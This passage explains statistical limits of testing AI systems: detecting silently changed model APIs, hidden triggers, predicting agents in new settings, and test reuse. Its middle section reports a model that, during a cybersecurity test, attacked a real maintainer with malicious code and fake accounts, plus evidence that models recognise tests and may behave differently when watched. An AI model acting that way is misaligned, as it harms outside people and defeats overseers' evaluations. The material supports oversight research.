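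Much of this saving disappears if the overseer wants to ignore small differences, such as those caused by rounding on different hardware. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies tests that must accept any system within a distance ε₁ of the reference and reject any beyond ε₂. When ε₁ is half of ε₂, the number of observations needed grows like k/log k instead of √k. For Llama 3's vocabulary, k/log k is about 30 times as large as √k. Ignoring very small differences, up to about 1/√k in this example, requires no extra observations.

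The saving also depends on when the overseer collects the observations. In *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples*, Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023) study observations drawn from sources that may differ. Suppose an overseer watches a system with 1,000 possible outputs for 500 days. One version of the system gives a single fixed output each day and never uses it on another day. A second version picks each output at random from two that it uses only on that day. With one observation a day, the overseer sees 500 different outputs from either version. With two a day, the day's observations always match in the first version but match only about half the time in the second. Garg and colleagues prove that two observations from each source are enough to restore the √k saving for large enough ε, provided the overseer records which observations came from the same source.

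### Comparing long outputs

Outputs of 50 tokens have so many possible forms that even √k observations are out of reach, and exact repeats hardly ever occur. The test by Gao and colleagues counts partial matches instead:

1. Choose a set of prompts, and collect several outputs to each from the reference and from the service. The main simulations used 25 passages from Wikipedia, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens.
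2. For every two outputs to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token. This measure of similarity is called a *kernel*.
3. Add the average similarity within the reference sample to the average within the service's sample, and subtract twice the average similarity between the two samples. If outputs in each sample agree at 12 positions on average, but outputs from different samples agree at only 10, the result is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4.
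4. Mix all the outputs together, divide them at random into two new samples, and repeat step 3. Do this many times to see what values chance alone produces.
5. Report a difference if fewer than 5 per cent of the random divisions give a value as large as the real one.

The test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4 per cent from 250 outputs. It also detected a model more than half the time after 42 steps of additional training, even when the training was on computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

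In their commercial audit, Gao and colleagues treated the difference between full and 16-bit precision as harmless, so they compared each service with the published Llama weights at both precisions. They flagged a service only if it differed from both versions, and 11 of the 31 services did. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the measured distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on coding problems, so an overseer cannot tell from a flag whether a service has become worse.

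The test cannot distinguish some systems, however many observations it uses. Suppose one system answers either "yes, safe" or "no, unsafe", with equal probability, and another answers either "yes, unsafe" or "no, safe", also with equal probability. At each position, each word has the same frequency in both systems, so the expected result of step 3 is zero even though the two never give the same answer.

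Other ways of summarising the text miss different changes. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) score each output on features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, then compare the two distributions of scores for each feature. Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm, so they divide the permitted false-alarm probability by the number of tests.

### Tests that need fewer queries

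A dishonest provider could recognise repeated test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore use prompts from real conversations and send each one to the service only once. For each of 100 prompts, they generate 100 outputs from their own copy of the model. They score every output by how far down the copy's list of likely tokens its words tend to be, then rank the service's output among the copy's 100. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so too many high or low ranks indicate that they differ.

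Zhu and colleagues simulated providers who sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to an altered model, and averaged the probability of detection over that range. For three models compressed to 4 bits per weight, the averages were 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59, higher than for the kernel test with the same number of queries. For compression to 8 bits, two of the three averages were 0.049, about the same as the test's false alarm rate of 5 per cent, so the test gave practically no information about those two models. It also works only for models that the overseer can run.

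The kernel test can also react to trivial differences. It flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the test flagged the model only 21 per cent of the time.

Chauvin and colleagues reduce the cost further with *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost tied for the highest score. At a temperature of 0.001, raising one of two tied scores by 0.01 moves that token's probability from 50 to 99.995 per cent. At a temperature of 1, it moves only to 50.25 per cent. A tiny change in the model can therefore produce an obvious change in its output, if the overseer has found the right prompt. Their method has three steps:

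1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that do not always produce the same first token.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times to record how often each token appears.
3. For each later check, send each prompt three times and compare the results with the record.

Each check takes 15 queries, each returning one token. On a benchmark of slightly altered models, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90 per cent of the time. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $67 for a version of the kernel test that did almost as well. The researchers found at least one border input on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints.

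Checks cost even less if a service reports token probabilities. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the single letter "x", requests one token and compares the average reported probabilities over time. It detected changes as small as one step of additional training and would cost 14 cents a year. Largely the same researchers developed both methods and the benchmark, so the methods could perform worse on other kinds of change.

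Frequent checks need a high threshold for reporting a change. An hourly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year. The researchers who tracked probabilities reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The monitor described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) combines evidence from successive checks.

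### How often commercial services change

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* tracked 189 endpoints from 10 providers with hourly queries for more than four months in 2025. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of the changes were to models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be stable. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

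Change rates differed between providers, from 2.2 changes a year per endpoint at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. OpenAI's endpoints were observed for a combined 6.9 years, so by the rule of three their true rate could still be as high as about 0.43 a year per endpoint, if the endpoints change independently.

Chauvin and colleagues found 8 lasting changes among 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints in 23 days, a rate of 2.4 a year per endpoint. The changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

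Resellers may also serve a different model from the one they advertise. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by their answers to factual questions at the edge of their knowledge, and found 7 of 28 resold endpoints inconsistent with the advertised model. Most of the inconsistencies involved expensive Claude models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by asking for something random and comparing the one-token answers, because models have characteristic preferences.

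Honest providers also run the same model in different ways, and a useful audit has to accept all of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore counts this variation as unchanged behaviour. Its audit kept false alarms within the intended rate on all 26 honest endpoints, and detected providers that sent 10 per cent of requests to another model. Each audit took a few hundred requests and cost cents in service charges.

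### What a passed test leaves open

A passed test covers only the prompts the overseer sent. A provider could change how a model answers questions about explosives and leave its responses to Wikipedia passages almost unchanged. Additional training often changes unrelated answers too, which is why a prompt as simple as "x" works so well for detecting it. A filter, or a rule that sends certain requests to another model, may not affect unrelated answers.

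The change may also be too small or too infrequent for an overseer to detect. If a provider sends 1 per cent of requests to a different model, a check with 15 queries has an 86 per cent chance of missing that model entirely. With 250 queries, the overseer would probably get two or three outputs from the other model, too few to stand out among the rest.

Even a small change can invalidate a certificate for a rare failure. Suppose an overseer has certified a failure rate below one in 1,000, and an update raises it to one in 100. The output distribution may have moved by a total variation distance of only about 0.01. Detecting a shift of that size in the next token after a single prompt would take roughly 3.6 million observations. An overseer who checked 299 fresh outputs for the certified behaviour would find at least one failure 95 per cent of the time, for about $10 if the outputs were short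 chat answers to prompts from logs. An overseer therefore needs both frequent, cheap checks for general changes and regular retests of the behaviour that matters.

### When a certificate should lapse

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that regulators assess a system once and then assume that the service stays the same. A certificate can instead state what the overseer tested, including the model version, system prompt, tools, settings and mix of inputs, and lapse at the earliest of four events:

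1. The operator changes any part of the tested configuration.
2. A monitor detects a change, or a retest finds more failures than the certificate allows.
3. The mix of inputs shifts so far that the failure rate could exceed the limit. The overseer can check this by multiplying the upper limit for each type of input by its current share and adding up the results.
4. A fixed period ends.

The fixed period covers changes that nobody announces or detects. If changes occur at random, λ times a year on average, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). This chance reaches 10 per cent after 45 days at 0.86 changes a year, and after 16 days at 2.4 a year. If a monitor caught nine out of ten changes, the chance of an undetected change would take ten times as long to reach 10 per cent. But the published rates leave out changes that the methods missed, and a monitor may catch a smaller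 share of real changes than it does on a benchmark.

If a system changes gradually, the overseer needs to test for a lower failure rate than the one they tolerate. An overseer who tolerates one failure in 1,000 could test for one in 2,000, which takes about 5,990 clean observations. If there is good reason to believe that the rate rises by at most 10⁻⁵ a day, the certificate can last 50 days. Without such a limit, the test shows only how the system behaved during testing.

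## When behaviour depends on something the tests rarely contain

An unchanged system can fail far more often in use than in testing if its failures depend on a condition that tests rarely contain. Such a condition is called a *trigger*, and it may be ordinary. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that a developer tests on data with very little snow and a customer then uses in snow on nearly every trip. A trigger can also be the absence of any sign that the system is being tested, so tests that the system recognises never contain this trigger.

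The methods for estimating very rare behaviours assume that tests come from the same source as later use, so they do not help with a failure that is rare in tests but common in use.

### Two systems that pass the same tests

Let q_test be the probability that a random test contains the trigger, and q_use the probability that an input in use does. Let L be the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. Srivastava compares two systems. One ignores the trigger, the other causes harm when it is present, and they behave identically on all other inputs. For at least one of them, any estimate of the risk in use from n random tests has an expected error of at least

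(q_use · L / 4) · (1 − q_test)ⁿ

The proof has four steps:

1. A test can tell the two systems apart only if it contains the trigger. The chance that none of the n tests does is (1 − q_test)ⁿ.
2. The systems' risks in use differ by at least q_use · L. An estimate above the midpoint between them is off by at least half that difference if the system is the safe one, and an estimate below the midpoint is off by as much if it is the unsafe one.
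3. Suppose a coin toss decides which system the overseer gets. If no test contains the trigger, the results look the same either way, and the overseer ends up on the wrong side of the midpoint half the time. The chance of this is at least ½(1 − q_test)ⁿ.
4. Multiplying this chance by the error of q_use · L/2 gives the bound. It is an average over the two systems, so the error for one of them must be at least as large.

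Suppose the trigger appears in one test in a million but in one use in ten, and always causes the maximum harm, so L is 1. After 100,000 tests, (1 − q_test)ⁿ is about 0.905 and the bound is about 0.023. A more direct argument gives a bound twice as large, about 0.045. If no test contains the trigger, the errors of any single estimate for the two systems add up to at least 0.1, so they average at least 0.05. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.905, the probability that no test contains the trigger, gives the new bound.

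The unsafe system in this example has about a 90 per cent chance of passing all 100,000 tests. If it does, the overseer applies the rule of three and reports a failure rate below one in 33,000. That bound is correct for the population the tests came from, but the system fails one time in ten in use.

More tests eventually lower the original bound, to 0.009 after a million tests and 0.001 after 3 million. But the theorem assumes the overseer knows both candidate systems and how common the trigger is in use. A real overseer who sees one failure in 3 million tests still has to work out what caused it and how often that cause will be present in use.

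The difference between q_test and q_use causes the problem. If the tests were drawn from real use, a sample of 29 would contain the trigger at least once with 95 per cent probability. Testing on prompts from usage logs is therefore a good defence against ordinary triggers such as snow, but there are no logs before a release.

### Choosing the inputs

An overseer who suspects that snow is a problem can test the car in snow. If the overseer has a list of 1,000 possible triggers and the real one always causes a failure, one test of each is enough. If it causes a failure one time in ten, the overseer needs about 29 tests of each, or 29,000 in all.

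Choosing inputs helps much less if the overseer has no idea what the trigger might be. Suppose the trigger is a particular combination of 20 yes-or-no features, which appears in about one random input in a million. If each correct feature changed the output slightly, the overseer could find all 20 by switching one feature at a time. But if an input with 19 correct features gets the same output as any other input without the trigger, earlier results don't help the overseer choose what to try next.

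Srivastava makes this precise by placing the triggers at random, so that each input has the same probability q_test of being one, whatever the results on other inputs. However the overseer chooses n inputs, the chance that any of them is a trigger is at most n · q_test. The expected error is then at least

(q_test · L / 4) · (1 − n · q_test)

In the example with 100,000 tests, this bound is only about 0.0000002, because it contains q_test where the earlier bound has q_use. Triggers placed at random are, on average, as rare in use as in tests, so the risk they hide is also about one in a million. The theorem therefore does not show that an overseer who chooses inputs could miss a one-in-ten risk.

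Srivastava shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a system can be unsafe on every input in use and still look safe to any overseer who has realistic computing power and can only query it. This requires a trigger that occurs in use but that the overseer cannot produce.

### What access to the internals would buy

An overseer with access to the model's internals could build a *probe*, a program that reads the internal activations and reports whether the trigger is active. If the probe flags a share s of inputs with the trigger and a share f of those without it, then according to Srivastava, estimating the risk to within ε takes on the order of 1/((s − f)²ε²) observations, regardless of q_test.

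However, the theorem assumes that the overseer has inputs from real use. With those, the overseer could run the system, judge the outputs and apply Hoeffding's formula. This would take on the order of 1/ε² observations and no probe, so the theorem does not show that a probe saves observations. A probe could still help if harm is hard to recognise in the outputs or appears only much later.

A probe could also help an overseer search for an unknown trigger. If the trigger is present in one input in a million and the probe wrongly flags one input in 1,000, the overseer has to examine about 1,000 flagged inputs to find a real one, rather than about a million unfiltered inputs. Such a probe is hard to build without examples of the trigger. In the earlier lie-detection experiment, even auditors with full access did much worse on kinds of lie they had not trained on.

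### Claims about every input

Some claims concern every input, such as the claim that a system always adds correctly. The earlier example of a million hidden failures illustrates a theorem that Wu and colleagues prove about such claims. Suppose an input consists of b yes-or-no features, so that there are 2ᵇ possible inputs, and the overseer wants to know how many of them the system fails on, to within M. If the number of tests T satisfies

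T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2ᵇ / 4

then no method can achieve this with a probability of two-thirds for every system that a modest circuit could implement. "Modest" here means a size proportional to b. The proof hides the failures in an interval:

1. Toss a coin. On heads the system is flawless, and on tails it fails on 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place.
2. As long as every test passes, the overseer gets the same results as with the flawless system and so goes on to choose the same inputs. These T inputs do not depend on where the interval is. If the method involves random choices, the argument applies to each possible set of choices.
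3. Each of these inputs has a probability of about (2M + 1)/2ᵇ of being in the interval, so the chance that any of them is there is at most about a quarter. The faulty system therefore passes every test at least three-quarters of the time.
4. After a clean test, the overseer has to give one number, but the true number of failures is either 0 or 2M + 1. No number is within M of both.
5. If the overseer's number is wrong for the flawless system, the overall chance of error is at least ½. If it is wrong for the faulty one, the chance is at least ½ × ¾, or 3/8. Both are more than the one-third that the overseer can afford.

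The example with a million hidden failures satisfies the condition for up to about 275,000 tests.

The condition limits the hidden failures to 1/(4T) of all inputs. After T random tests without a failure, the rule of three can only rule out failure rates above 3/T, so the theorem doesn't contradict the bounds on average failure rates. With 100 features and a billion tests, about 3 × 10²⁰ failures could stay hidden, but they would make up only one in 4 billion inputs.

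Whether such a small share matters depends on the claim and on how people use the system. A single failure refutes a claim that the system never fails. The share also counts every possible input equally, although people send some inputs more often than others. If the interval contained all requests from one large customer, it could account for a tenth of real use, as in Srivastava's first theorem.

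The theorem does not apply to parity functions because any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs. One of the two functions must count a feature that the other does not, and switching that feature changes only the first function's output. If we pair inputs that differ only in this feature, the functions therefore agree on one input in each pair and disagree on the other.

A standard result in coding theory extends this to more complicated rules. Suppose a rule multiplies together groups of up to d features, each counted as 0 or 1, adds up the products and outputs whether the total is odd. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on at least 1/2ᵈ of all inputs. For d = 3, 23 random tests detect a wrong rule with 95 per cent probability. For d = 20, reaching the same probability can take 3.1 million tests, and if d equals the number of features, two rules may differ on only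 one input. Even when the system is simple, the overseer has to know that any faulty version would differ from the correct one on a sizeable share of inputs.

### From one environment to another

An overseer who knows an agent's behaviour in one environment perfectly may still be unable to predict it in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study agents that choose the action with the best expected result according to an internal model of cause and effect. They assume this model correctly predicts the results of every action in the environment where the overseer has watched the agent. The agent doesn't need to contain anything like such a model, as long as it chooses as if it did.

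In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for patients who fall into five equally common groups. The developer then deploys it for patients who also take a second drug that improves blood pressure. Two models of cause and effect fit everything the overseer has observed:

| Situation | Patients who recover with A | Patients who recover with B |
|---|---|---|
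| Without the second drug (observed) | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| With it, according to the first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With it, according to the second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

Two of the five groups already have good blood pressure, so the second drug changes nothing for them. A works for one of these two groups and B works for both. Nobody has observed the other three groups with improved blood pressure. In the first model, B would work for two of them and A for none, while in the second, A would work for all three and B for none. An agent that uses the first model will therefore choose B, and one that uses the second will choose A. No amount of data from the original patients can show which model the agent uses.

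Bellot and colleagues derive exactly when an overseer can rule out an action. In the simplest case, the overseer takes the cases that already meet the new condition and calculates each action's successes among them as a share of all cases. The overseer can rule out A only if B's share exceeds A's by more than the share of cases that do not meet the condition. In the example, B leads by one-fifth, but three-fifths of patients do not already have good blood pressure, so the overseer cannot rule out A. If 90 per cent of patients already had good blood pressure, a lead of just over 10 percentage points would be enough. As with triggers, a prediction is reliable only if the new condition was already common in the observations.

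If the agent knows that some part of the environment has changed but not how, the overseer can never rule out any action. Information about the new environment can help but may not be enough. In another version of the example, the new patients are older, and the share with high blood pressure rises from 40 to 90 per cent. Even if the overseer and the agent both know these figures, the bound cannot rule out either treatment.

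Weaker assumptions about the agent make prediction even harder. In the original example, the lowest possible value of B's advantage over A in the agent's model is −0.4, where −1 would mean that the overseer learns nothing from the observations. If the model's probabilities may be off by a total variation distance of 0.1, the lowest possible value falls to −0.55. If the agent instead pursues a substitute goal, and the overseer knows only that this goal counts at least 90 per cent of recovered patients as recovered, the guaranteed lower limit is −0.64. Observing the agent in several environments, or knowing more about causes and effects, narrows the range of possible values again.

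### Evidence that systems recognise tests

Evaluators of current AI agents worry most about behaviour that depends on whether a situation looks like a test. OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often detect when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

How often a model mentions a test is a poor measure of how often it could recognise one. In late 2025, in tests of whether coding assistants would sabotage safety research, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 suggested it might be in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could tell tests from real use. A larger study from 2026, which followed a serious incident at the UK AI Security Institute, also clearly shows this difference between mentioning and recognising a test.

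In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test had internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the challenge that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

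In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case at the institute, with simulated tools and no internet access. They restarted the task just before the model submitted its code and added up to 16 statements to its notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

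With about four statements added, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run observed, even with all 16 statements added. If there were 25 such runs, as the study's design implies, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its attack rate is 86 to 100 per cent. After the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

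Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5. An overseer therefore can't rely on questions, even thousands of them, to predict what an agent will do during a long task.

The researchers then built 100 similar simulated scenarios and ran each two to five times per model to see how often models would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

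| Model | Runs | Share with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they also wrote much more often in their reasoning that the task might be an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so how often it recognised the test during the task is unknown.

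Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether better alignment or better recognition explains the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause. If a model recognises a share r of tests and never attacks in those, its measured attack rate is 1 − r times its rate in unrecognised situations. For recognition alone to reduce a rate of 60 per cent to the 0.3 per cent measured for Mythos 5.1, that model would have to recognise 99.5 per cent of the tests. Much less recognition could be enough if alignment also improved.

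Among OpenAI's models, the rate of attempted deliveries rose instead, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In 89 per cent of runs, Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Recognising that a situation is artificial can bias a model's measured attack rate in either direction. The model may attack more than it would in reality if it treats its surroundings as simulated, because it expects no one to be harmed, or less if it suspects that its alignment is being tested.

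A clean score can also depend on an obstacle in the test. When GPT-5.5 did not carry out an attack, its reasoning mainly referred to practical barriers, so it might attack where those barriers are absent. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly referred to harm or the limits of the task. If each of the 100 scenarios counts as one observation, Opus 5.5's clean result rules out an attack rate above 3 per cent in similar simulations, with 95 per cent confidence.

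Models also mistake real situations for tests. Mythos 5 often described the real maintainer as simulated, and one of its most common reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. Such reasoning appeared in 0.76 per cent of OpenAI's internal use, according to a September 2026 system card from the company that Järviniemi and colleagues cite. They therefore advise evaluators to take harmful behaviour seriously even if the model describes its surroundings as simulated.

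### How realistic a test has to be

A system can recognise tests only to the extent that they differ from real use. Srivastava notes that if the total variation distance between the inputs in tests and in use is τ, the resulting error in the estimated risk is at most τL, where L is the largest possible loss. If a test and a real task are equally likely to be shown, the best possible guesser identifies which it is with probability ½ + τ/2. So if a model can sort tests from real tasks with 70 per cent accuracy, τ is at least 0.4, and the failure rate in use could be 40 percentage points higher than in the tests.

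To certify a failure rate of one in 1,000 on the realism of the tests alone, the overseer would need τ to be well below 0.001. Even at 0.001, the best guesser would be right only 50.05 per cent of the time. Simulated tasks for agents fall far short of that standard if models can point out fabricated tool results. The measured rate can still be right when τ is large, because a system may recognise a test and behave as usual, but the overseer then needs some other reason to believe that the system behaves as usual.

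The rate of a behaviour can vary greatly with the conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases among about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, or one in 47,000. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only four cases of that severity, or one in 120 million. In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in about one run in five. These figures cover different models, tasks and kinds of action, so they are only roughly comparable. But an overseer who knew only the rate across all 481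 million transcripts would have had little warning of the UK result.

### Whether training produces such systems

The impossibility theorems describe systems that behave exactly like a safe system unless a trigger is present, and that trigger is much more common in use than in tests. One objection is that nobody will train such systems. Srivastava partly accepts this, saying that the proofs use worst-case systems and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

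A system can have the first property without bad intentions or bad luck. The car in snow has it, and so does a language model whose developers tested it on few abusive messages, even though some of its users send almost nothing else. Mythos 5's answers to questions about an attack were a poor guide to its actions during a task, which is evidence that a related problem can result from a leading developer's own training.

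The second property is much more demanding, and several findings suggest that real models rarely have it in full. Additional training on one subject often changes unrelated answers too, and the riskiest queries in a small test often give useful forecasts for a larger deployment. Mythos 5 also attacked in many of the institute's tests, so its behaviour was plainly visible. If a system shows traces of a problem without the trigger, an overseer may be able to detect it. However, an overseer needs earlier outputs for comparison to notice changed answers, and none of these findings rules out a system that shows no traces.

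Such a system could follow a rule as simple as the hidden interval, such as checking whether the date is past a certain day. Training would not obviously produce this rule by accident, but it may produce it if it rewards good behaviour only in recognisable tests or if someone deliberately plants a trigger. UK AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported in October 2025 that attacks that corrupt a model's training data may be easier than people had believed. This makes planted triggers more plausible but is little evidence about accidental ones.

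Passing the tests cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect the models to pass. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests. After its tests in 2025, the institute warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

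An overseer's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how likely a hidden trigger seemed before testing. Suppose the overseer starts with a 1 per cent probability that the system is the unsafe one from the first example, whose trigger appears in one test in a million and one use in ten. After 100,000 clean tests, that probability has fallen only to 0.91 per cent. The expected failure rate in use is then about one in 1,100, an estimate that depends almost entirely on the overseer's initial probability.

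Overseers could get better evidence by comparing test results with what happens later. If they predicted the failure rates of 100 unrelated behaviours from tests, measured the same rates in use and found no large discrepancy, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 3 per cent of similar predictions would be badly wrong. They would need a way to find failures in records of real use, and millions of records for the rarest behaviours. Researchers could also plant triggers in models and measure how often auditors find them without being told they are there, though accidental triggers might be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

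## When tests are reused or the system is tuned to pass them

A test can cover every condition that matters and still mislead if the developer has already used its results to choose or change the system. The standard guarantees assume the developer has not done this. If a developer picks a system because it did well on the test inputs, part of that result is luck that will not carry over to new inputs. This dependence of later choices on earlier results is called *adaptivity*, and it causes errors even if nobody cheats and the test questions stay secret.

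### How a score rises when nothing improves

Suppose a system fails on 5 per cent of inputs, and the developer tries 100 new wordings of its system prompt. Each wording changes which inputs the system fails on but not its overall failure rate. The developer runs every version on the same 1,000 test inputs and keeps the best. A typical version fails about 50 times, give or take 7, but the best of the 100 fails only about 34 times. The developer reports a failure rate of 3.4 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent interval from 2.4 to 4.7 per cent, while the true rate is still 5 per cent.

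This error is easy to correct if the developer listed all 100 versions before testing. As with a list of behaviours named in advance, the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions. At 95 per cent confidence, testing 100 versions takes about 2.2 times as many observations as testing one.

The correction fails if the developer uses the scores to design the next version. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning competitions, where a public leaderboard shows how well each submission did on a hidden set of answers. For yes-or-no questions, the attack has three steps:

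1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least one half.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the kept lists give.

With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random lists, the best single list would score about 52.6 per cent. Each kept list is right on only about 50.6 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote of the roughly 500 kept lists is right on about 61 per cent, because each is right slightly more often than wrong. On new questions, the majority vote would be right half the time. Nobody could have registered this final list as a candidate in advance, because it depends on all 1,000 scores. The false gain from the majority vote grows like √(k/n) for k submissions and n questions, while the gain from picking the best of k grows only like √(ln k/n).

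### Why noise makes a test last longer

The simplest protection is to use fresh observations for every question the developer asks, such as "how often does this version fail?" For k questions this takes about k/ε² observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) showed that the overseer can reuse one set of observations for all the questions by adding random noise to each answer, and that the number needed then grows only with √k. The table gives rough counts for an ε of 0.05, without constants or further logarithmic factors.

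| How the developer chooses the questions | Observations needed | 100 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in advance | ln(k)/ε² | 1,800 | 3,700 |
| Each after seeing earlier answers, fresh data every time | k/ε² | 40,000 | 4 million |
| Each after seeing earlier answers, one data set and noisy answers | √k/ε² | 4,000 | 40,000 |

Noise helps because it hides the influence of any single observation, a property called *differential privacy*. The argument runs as follows:

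1. Suppose that replacing any one test observation would barely change the probability of the developer ending up with a particular system.
2. Replace one observation with a new one from the same source. The developer would have chosen almost the same way, so on average the chosen system does about as well on the new observation as on the old one.
3. This is true of every observation in the test, so the system's score on the whole test is close to its score on new inputs.

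The same reasoning gives the number of observations needed. Changing one of n observations moves their average by at most 1/n. If the noise is typically about ε in size, each answer leaks roughly 1/(nε) about any one observation. According to *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), the total leak over k answers is about √k times the leak from one, not k times. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that this total, √k/(nε), also limits how far the test score can be from the true value, up to a constant factor. Keeping that difference below ε requires n to be about √k/ε².

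In the competition example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would cut the majority vote's score from 61 to about 52 per cent. A real improvement of 15 points would still stand out.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reduces the observations needed further with a program that compares a result on the developer's own data with the result on the hidden test. The program releases a noisy version of the test result only when the two differ, and otherwise just confirms that they are close. With a hidden test of n observations, it can answer a number of questions exponential in n, as long as the developer overfits no more than about n² times. For k arbitrary questions, needing about √k observations is close to the best possible. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method that runs in reasonable time can correctly answer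 many more than n² questions from an opponent who knows the true distribution.

### Leaderboards that show only a new best score

A leaderboard can do better because it does not have to score every submission accurately. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Of 1,000 random lists in the attack, only seven or eight would be expected to set a record. The rest produce no information, so the majority vote has few useful scores to combine. The number of observations needed grows with log k instead of √k, but also with 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε².

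The guarantee comes from counting the possible histories of feedback. Each history leads to one final system, so if there are N histories, there are only N systems to allow for, and the error is at most

√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a stricter version that reports only whether a submission improved on the best so far. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 observations, there are about 14 million ways to reach the seventh improvement. With 95 per cent confidence across all seven, the error is at most 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the last.

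Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, since each account has its own record to beat. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the observations needed grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

### When a leaderboard has many winners

Modern benchmarks usually report several scores, such as accuracy on different tasks, safety and cost. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (September 2026), Allouah and Duchi asked whether the Ladder keeps its advantage on such benchmarks. In their setting, a benchmark has d criteria and a fixed hidden test. In each of k rounds, a developer submits a model and a user chooses how to weight the criteria. The leaderboard then reports only the best weighted score so far. The model and the weights may both depend on all earlier reports.

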